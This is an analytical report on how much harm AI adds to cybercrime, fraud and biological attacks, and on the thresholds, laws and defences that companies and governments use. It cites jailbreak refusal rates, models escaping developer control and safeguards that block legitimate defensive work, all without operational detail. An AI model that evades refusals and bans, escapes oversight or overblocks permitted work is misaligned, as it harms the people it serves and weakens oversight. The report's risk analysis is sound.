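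The table also counts only extra attacks, not gains by people who were already attacking. This matters most for the strong attackers. The researchers assumed that AI would draw newcomers into attacks on well-defended organisations, where most would fail. If AI also helped experienced groups using unknown flaws raise their success rate from 20% to 22%, it would add $2.5 billion, ten times the total for the two most skilled rows. The same rise for phishing, from 10% to 12%, would add $16 billion. Low-skill attacks would probably still add the most harm, but the claim that AI adds almost nothing for the strongest attackers depends on leaving out the way they would be most likely to gain.

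Most of the estimated added harm does not depend on test results. Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step corporate network in six of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues used that 60% as the success rate for attacks on larger companies. If no model had ever finished the network, their total would still be about $50 billion. They also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack, which gave 8.4%. The gap is probably due in part to AISI's network having no defenders and starting the model inside, while the step-by-step estimate includes getting in. The researchers flag the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from attacks on larger companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

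A figure like $67.9 billion therefore looks far more exact than it is. Uncertainty in the baseline alone gives a range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although their use of it is probably most mature in spam filters and fraud checks. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The calculation supports a range of roughly ten billion to over a hundred billion dollars a year, if its assumptions about attackers are about right. Writing the assumptions down still helps, because a critic can change one and see how the total changes, which is impossible with a phrase like "significant uplift".

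### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages and multiplied the chances of success at each, but they did not estimate the number of attempts or the deaths per attack, so they reached no final figure.

Estimates of the harm AI adds are harder to check for biological attacks than for hacking, mainly because biological attacks lack a baseline. Companies report thousands of break-ins a year, so researchers can correct a bad estimate of a hacker's success rate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers put the modern rate at effectively zero. Experts can only guess how a hypothetical attacker would do, and there is no record to check their guesses against.

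The tests are also too patchy. The researchers found none that covered the whole attack, that several companies accepted, and that models had not already mastered. Models have largely mastered questions about planning, which is only an early stage. The laboratory trials with beginners suggest that the bottleneck is the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, and no standard test covers the last of these. Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest. Scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so this may all be noise.

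The bottleneck argument is only partly reassuring. An attacker may have more than one way through a stage and needs only one to work, so a single low percentage for that stage can understate the danger. Laboratory automation and biological design tools could also make the practical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the bottleneck as something to keep monitoring.

### Rare and very large losses

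Averages can mislead when a few events do most of the damage. If 999 attacks cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1 million, a hundred times the typical loss. A random survey of 80 of those victims would miss the $1 billion loss more than nine times in ten. The UK survey behind the $500 billion estimate has this problem because it had cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses. Murray and colleagues' estimates have it too, because they asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and people find it hard to judge the odds and size of extreme events. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

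*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the harm from worms that destroy or lock data as they spread. It puts the cost of two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. WannaCry's code contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

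Worms have an unusually clear bottleneck. The attacker needs an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used them in both worms within two months. The leak closely resembles an experiment that removes a single bottleneck.

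Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters (17 to 21 people in each round) to imagine that an AI without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months. The typical respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The researchers estimated with their own model that the first such worm would add $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year on average. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

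The typical expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the typical superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts came before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They can't rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would already be enough. Developers may release one in 2027.

Judged only by average harm, worms rank well below phishing, fraud and small-company ransomware, to which Anterola and colleagues attribute tens of billions of dollars. A severe disease outbreak is harder to rank. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought a very strong result for AI in a laboratory trial would raise the yearly chance of one from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, that rise would add an average of $4 billion a year, about as much as the worms. If it cost $10 trillion, the rise would add $40 billion a year, close to the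 figure for all the low-skill cybercrime.

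## Thresholds, access limits and defences

Nobody can yet predict with much confidence how much harm a new AI model will add, but companies and lawmakers still have to decide which models need special precautions. They do this by setting thresholds. A developer whose model passes one must take precautions such as blocking certain requests or delaying the release.

A threshold can describe either what a model can do or how much harm it is likely to cause. People care about harm, but ability is easier to test. A company that uses a harm threshold has to make estimates as unreliable as those of researchers who try to put a yearly dollar figure on AI's contribution to cybercrime.

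### Three companies' thresholds

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that Anthropic had none. Its 2025 policy had described the hacking abilities that worried the company but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the subject. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research.

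| Company | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no person involved, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single goal | High: helps people with basic training make known threats. Critical: helps experts develop dangerous new ones, or completes the whole process itself using laboratory equipment |
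| Google | One critical level: helps attackers enough to add harm on a severe scale | A critical level for severe harm, and a lower "tracked" level for significant harm |
| Anthropic | None | Known weapons: significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree. New weapons: replaces scarce world-class specialists |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra's release and parts of its development while it strengthened its protections.

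Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google's critical level describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common rule. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. A model could also reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's critical level, because Google's depends on how much worse attacks would be than without generative AI.

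The comparison used Google's September 2025 policy. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added tracked levels for dangers that are less than severe, but not for cyberattacks. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google has since reported that it couldn't rule out that its Gemini 4 Argon model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information.

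Anthropic apparently hasn't been careless about hacking, despite the missing threshold. It restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, five months before OpenAI first rated a model Critical. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document with risk tiers for cyberattacks. But without the threshold, customers and regulators have less of a commitment to hold Anthropic to about when it would restrict its next hacking model.

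### Which baseline a threshold uses

OpenAI's biological High level compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from drifting. If each new model made an offender 10% more capable than the last, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would make the offender about 2.6 times as capable.

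When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers the models already available. If other public models are about as capable and have few protections, it may conclude that its own model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, since uplift depends on what offenders already have. But if every company reasons this way, the developer with the weakest protections sets the standard for all of them.

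Anthropic rewrote its policy in February partly because of this problem. It had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now separates the measures it will take alone from a stricter list that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it can't commit to the stricter list by itself. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but no company is currently bound by the stricter list.

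Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its definition of help with new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May. Shortly afterwards it released Mythos 5 and called its judgment on that threshold much less clear than before. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Companies have good reasons to revise a policy when models outgrow the tests behind it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or only more convenient for the company. In thezvi's view the three companies' decisions have been reasonable so far, but "no one is willing to commit to anything".

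### The legal line

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern the risk that an AI model materially contributes to a catastrophe, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, large AI developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law creates no new offence for criminals who misuse a model.

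SB 53's definition is narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would be. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot's advice on an ordinary bomb would therefore not count, however many people the bomb killed. A hacking campaign that a person supervised closely might not count either. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. OpenAI cited public availability in its own defence after the Florida State University shooting.

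Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway would probably have crossed the threshold if an AI model had given the cult expert help, because the attack seriously injured so many people. Everyday fraud falls far below it. The public reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025, which would be under the threshold even if one criminal had caused them all in a single day.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which it doesn't define by a death toll. The code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 names four of these risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The European approach can cover harms that California's definition leaves out, but each company that signs the code sets its own risk tiers and explains which ones it considers unacceptable.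 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four risks. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, so regulators have largely adopted the industry's idea of which risks matter.

The word "catastrophic" means different things in different documents. California's definition starts at 51 casualties. In Anthropic's policy, the word means something like a threat to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems, and the policy's higher threshold covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic deals with California's definition in separate documents.

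### Crimes below every line

Fraud, sexual image abuse, most ransomware and nearly all conventional violence fall below these thresholds. Meta and Google come closest to covering fraud. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta's thresholds include large-scale fraud, and Google has a critical level for manipulation that could cause large-scale harm. When they made their comparison in January 2026, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful cyber requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not set thresholds for it.

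A company can still act against misuse that falls below its thresholds. Anthropic's usage policy bans many things that its catastrophe policy doesn't mention, and OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account over scenarios of gun violence, months before the killings. But no published rule defines how much extra fraud would be too much.

Criminal law covers fraud and extortion whatever tool the offender uses, and some governments have added to it. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. In 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. US judges could already lengthen a fraud sentence for "sophisticated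 means".

Longer prison sentences deter offenders only if they expect to face a court. The FBI said in its September 2026 cyber strategy that hackers often work from countries beyond the immediate reach of US police, so it also tries to seize their money, servers and tools. A special penalty for using AI would also apply equally to a scam worker who corrects their grammar with a chatbot and one who clones a relative's voice. The offence of publishing fake intimate images avoids this problem by defining the harm rather than the tool.

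### What each defence acts on

Each of the main defences mostly lowers one or two of the factors in expected harm:

| Defence | What it mainly lowers | Where it helps most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | Attempts and success | Advanced hacking and weapons | Open-weight models and stolen accounts |
| Restricted release | Attempts with the strongest tools | Attacks using unknown flaws | Ends when other models catch up |
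| Faster patching | Success | Break-ins | Old equipment and stolen passwords |
| Taking plant equipment off the internet | Success | Water, power and factories | Attackers who cross from the office network |
| Payment checks | Harm per success | Fraud | Cryptocurrency |
| Screening DNA orders | Success | Biological weapons | Suppliers that don't screen |

### Refusals and bans

OpenAI tested its models on "jailbreaks", which are requests written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

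A 1 in 12 chance of getting through does little to stop someone who can keep trying. If every try were independent, a person with eight tries would get through about half the time. If OpenAI banned them after three failures, their chance would drop to about 23%. Refusals and bans work much better together, and OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. An attacker with a supply of stolen accounts or API keys can start again after each ban, which is one reason the trade in stolen AI access matters.

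These safeguards also stop honest people. OpenAI warned that extra checks could slow, pause or end legitimate work, including defensive security. If Brackwater Tiles' only IT worker asked Astra whether a flaw in the company's website could be exploited, the request could look much like a criminal's.

### Restricted release

Companies have given their strongest hacking models to trusted defenders first. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's later approach to it. OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and said that paying users would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and wider access for defenders was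 to follow.

Google restricts the whole model at first, but not for long. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Carbon went to selected security companies first, as Argon had. Argon was in the public Gemini app about two weeks after its launch. A software maker can find and fix some flaws in that time, but many customers would not have installed the fixes by then.

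OpenAI's approach lasts longer and leaves more people out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to close vulnerabilities. A small water utility is unlikely to be among the first testers, though it benefits if the maker of its control software is one.

### When anyone can download the model

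Refusals, bans and restricted release all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a model that the developer offers to the public through its own service, and lower for one that only approved users can reach. It can be higher than 1 for an open-weight model, because users can alter the model and build it into automated attack tools.

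If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, restricting a closed model mostly delays criminals' access to similar capabilities. Suppose an unrestricted hacking model would add $500 million of harm a month, and an open-weight equivalent appears six months later. A perfect restriction would prevent at most $3 billion of harm during those six months. It would also prevent some later harm if defenders used the delay to fix flaws that the open model's users would otherwise exploit, so the value of the delay depends heavily on what approved users of the closed model do with it.

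Some controls remain when a model's weights are public. The best open models are too large for most people's computers, so many offenders rent access from a company that runs the model for them. That company could refuse requests and ban accounts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these hosts, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. Such rules would do little about hosts in countries that don't adopt them, or about models small enough to run at home.

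Refusals by the leading developers can't do much to reduce phishing, because small open models already write good personalised phishing emails. Refusals matter more for attacks that exploit unknown software flaws, since Kimi K3, one of the best open models, was still poor at writing exploits in July 2026.

### Checks on plants, payments and DNA orders

Some defences don't depend on AI companies. Attackers found the Siemens controllers in the August 2026 warning by scanning the internet, so an operator who disconnects a controller from the internet removes the easiest way in. Small utilities often leave equipment connected so that a few staff can look after many sites. If they disconnected it, they would have to pay for safer remote access or send people out. Disconnecting equipment doesn't stop an attacker who comes through the office network, as Booz Allen's mock factory showed, but it adds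 steps where the attacker might be noticed. The FBI is assigning an industrial-systems specialist to each of its field offices to help victims when these defences fail.

Payment checks work at the end of a fraud, after the deception has succeeded. Since October 2024, UK banks have usually had to refund customers whom criminals tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. They can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Refunds don't recover the money from the criminal, but they give banks a strong reason to stop the payment. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team works with US banks to freeze fraudulent transfers and helps return hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is less than 5% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported in 2025.

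Payment checks work however good the AI model is, because a gang gains nothing from a convincing message if it can't collect the money. The checks work best for bank transfers, such as those in business email fraud. When a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a scammer, no bank at the receiving end can hold or return it, although the FBI can sometimes trace and seize the funds.

Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by comparing each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If a plot depends on ordered DNA, refusing the order can stop it, however much advice the plotters got from a chatbot. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but an offender needs only one that doesn't. Screening also can't stop someone who gets a dangerous organism from nature or a laboratory.

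AI design tools can make screening harder, because a sequence that works like a known toxin may not resemble it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers ran this test on computers and made none of the proteins. The result suggests that suppliers can keep up if someone tests their software regularly, though a 3% miss rate matters if a single success could cause an epidemic.

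### Repairing software faster than attackers can use it

Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Newly disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. The jump in zero-days is too large to be ordinary variation, but the August figure covers only one month, and a single campaign can use several flaws. Google can also count only the exploits that someone noticed.

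If a software maker uses AI to find and fix 50 flaws, it adds 50 to the number of disclosed flaws. The fixes protect everyone who installs them but put everyone else at more risk. After the surge in flaws that companies found with Mythos Preview, customers probably have far more fixes to install than they did a year ago.

Attackers were getting faster before AI could write exploits. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the average time they took to exploit a newly fixed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Systems such as exploit_agent, which automatically compares old and new code, could shorten this to a day or less.

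A simple calculation shows who suffers from this. Suppose that a company installs all its updates on a fixed schedule, and that each fix comes out at a random point between two installation days. This is the average number of days on which attackers could exploit a given flaw before the company installs the fix:

| The company installs updates | Exploit ready after 63 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
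|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Every 30 days | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Every 7 days | 0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Companies that update their software every three months were fairly safe when exploits took two months to appear, but they have been badly exposed for years. A further speed-up from five days to one hardly changes their position. It matters much more to companies that update weekly, whose exposure rises about ninefold, though they are still far safer than those that update every three months.

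Colleen Ferranti of the FBI said in September 2026 that organisations can no longer patch quarterly and need to patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Patching faster raises the risk of installing a faulty update. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A company can reduce this risk by installing an update on a few machines first and waiting some hours, but a plant that can't stop its pumps may have no spare machines to try it on.

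Patching also doesn't protect against stolen passwords, which attackers still use in many break-ins. Ferranti's colleague Jason Bilnoski said that the measures that would have stopped past attacks, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, will also stop those of the next 18 months. His prediction fits the ARTEX cases, in which the attackers mostly used known weaknesses, but it fits zero-days less well.

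### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. It argues that software makers can search their own code for flaws before release, often with better models than criminals can get. They also have the full source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program. A fix protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. On this view, AI could eventually leave far fewer flaws for attackers to find. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

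Defenders have to fix every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Organisations that install fixes late, or run equipment whose maker no longer supplies them, benefit little when AI finds and fixes flaws, and they are still exposed when those flaws become public. An understaffed utility, for example, may not schedule the work to install a fix even if AI wrote it in minutes. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have lasted for decades.

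Each argument seems right about different victims. The optimistic one is strongest for browsers, phones and cloud services, whose makers have skilled staff and can update most users automatically. That should make unknown flaws scarcer over time, which helps most against the skilled attackers who rely on them. It also helps protect large companies from ransomware if they patch quickly. The pessimistic argument better fits small businesses such as Brackwater and many water and power operators, which are exposed to ransomware and sabotage through old flaws that cheap agents can find.

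Neither argument applies well to fraud or disease, because people can't be patched like software. A bank can improve its checks within weeks, and spam filters can learn to spot new kinds of message, but someone who gets a call from a cloned voice still has to decide whether to hang up. With a new disease, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine. Britain and the United States began vaccinating against COVID-19 about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer. An early lead in AI therefore protects people against a biological attack mainly if governments and companies use it to improve screening, detection and vaccine production before anyone attempts one.
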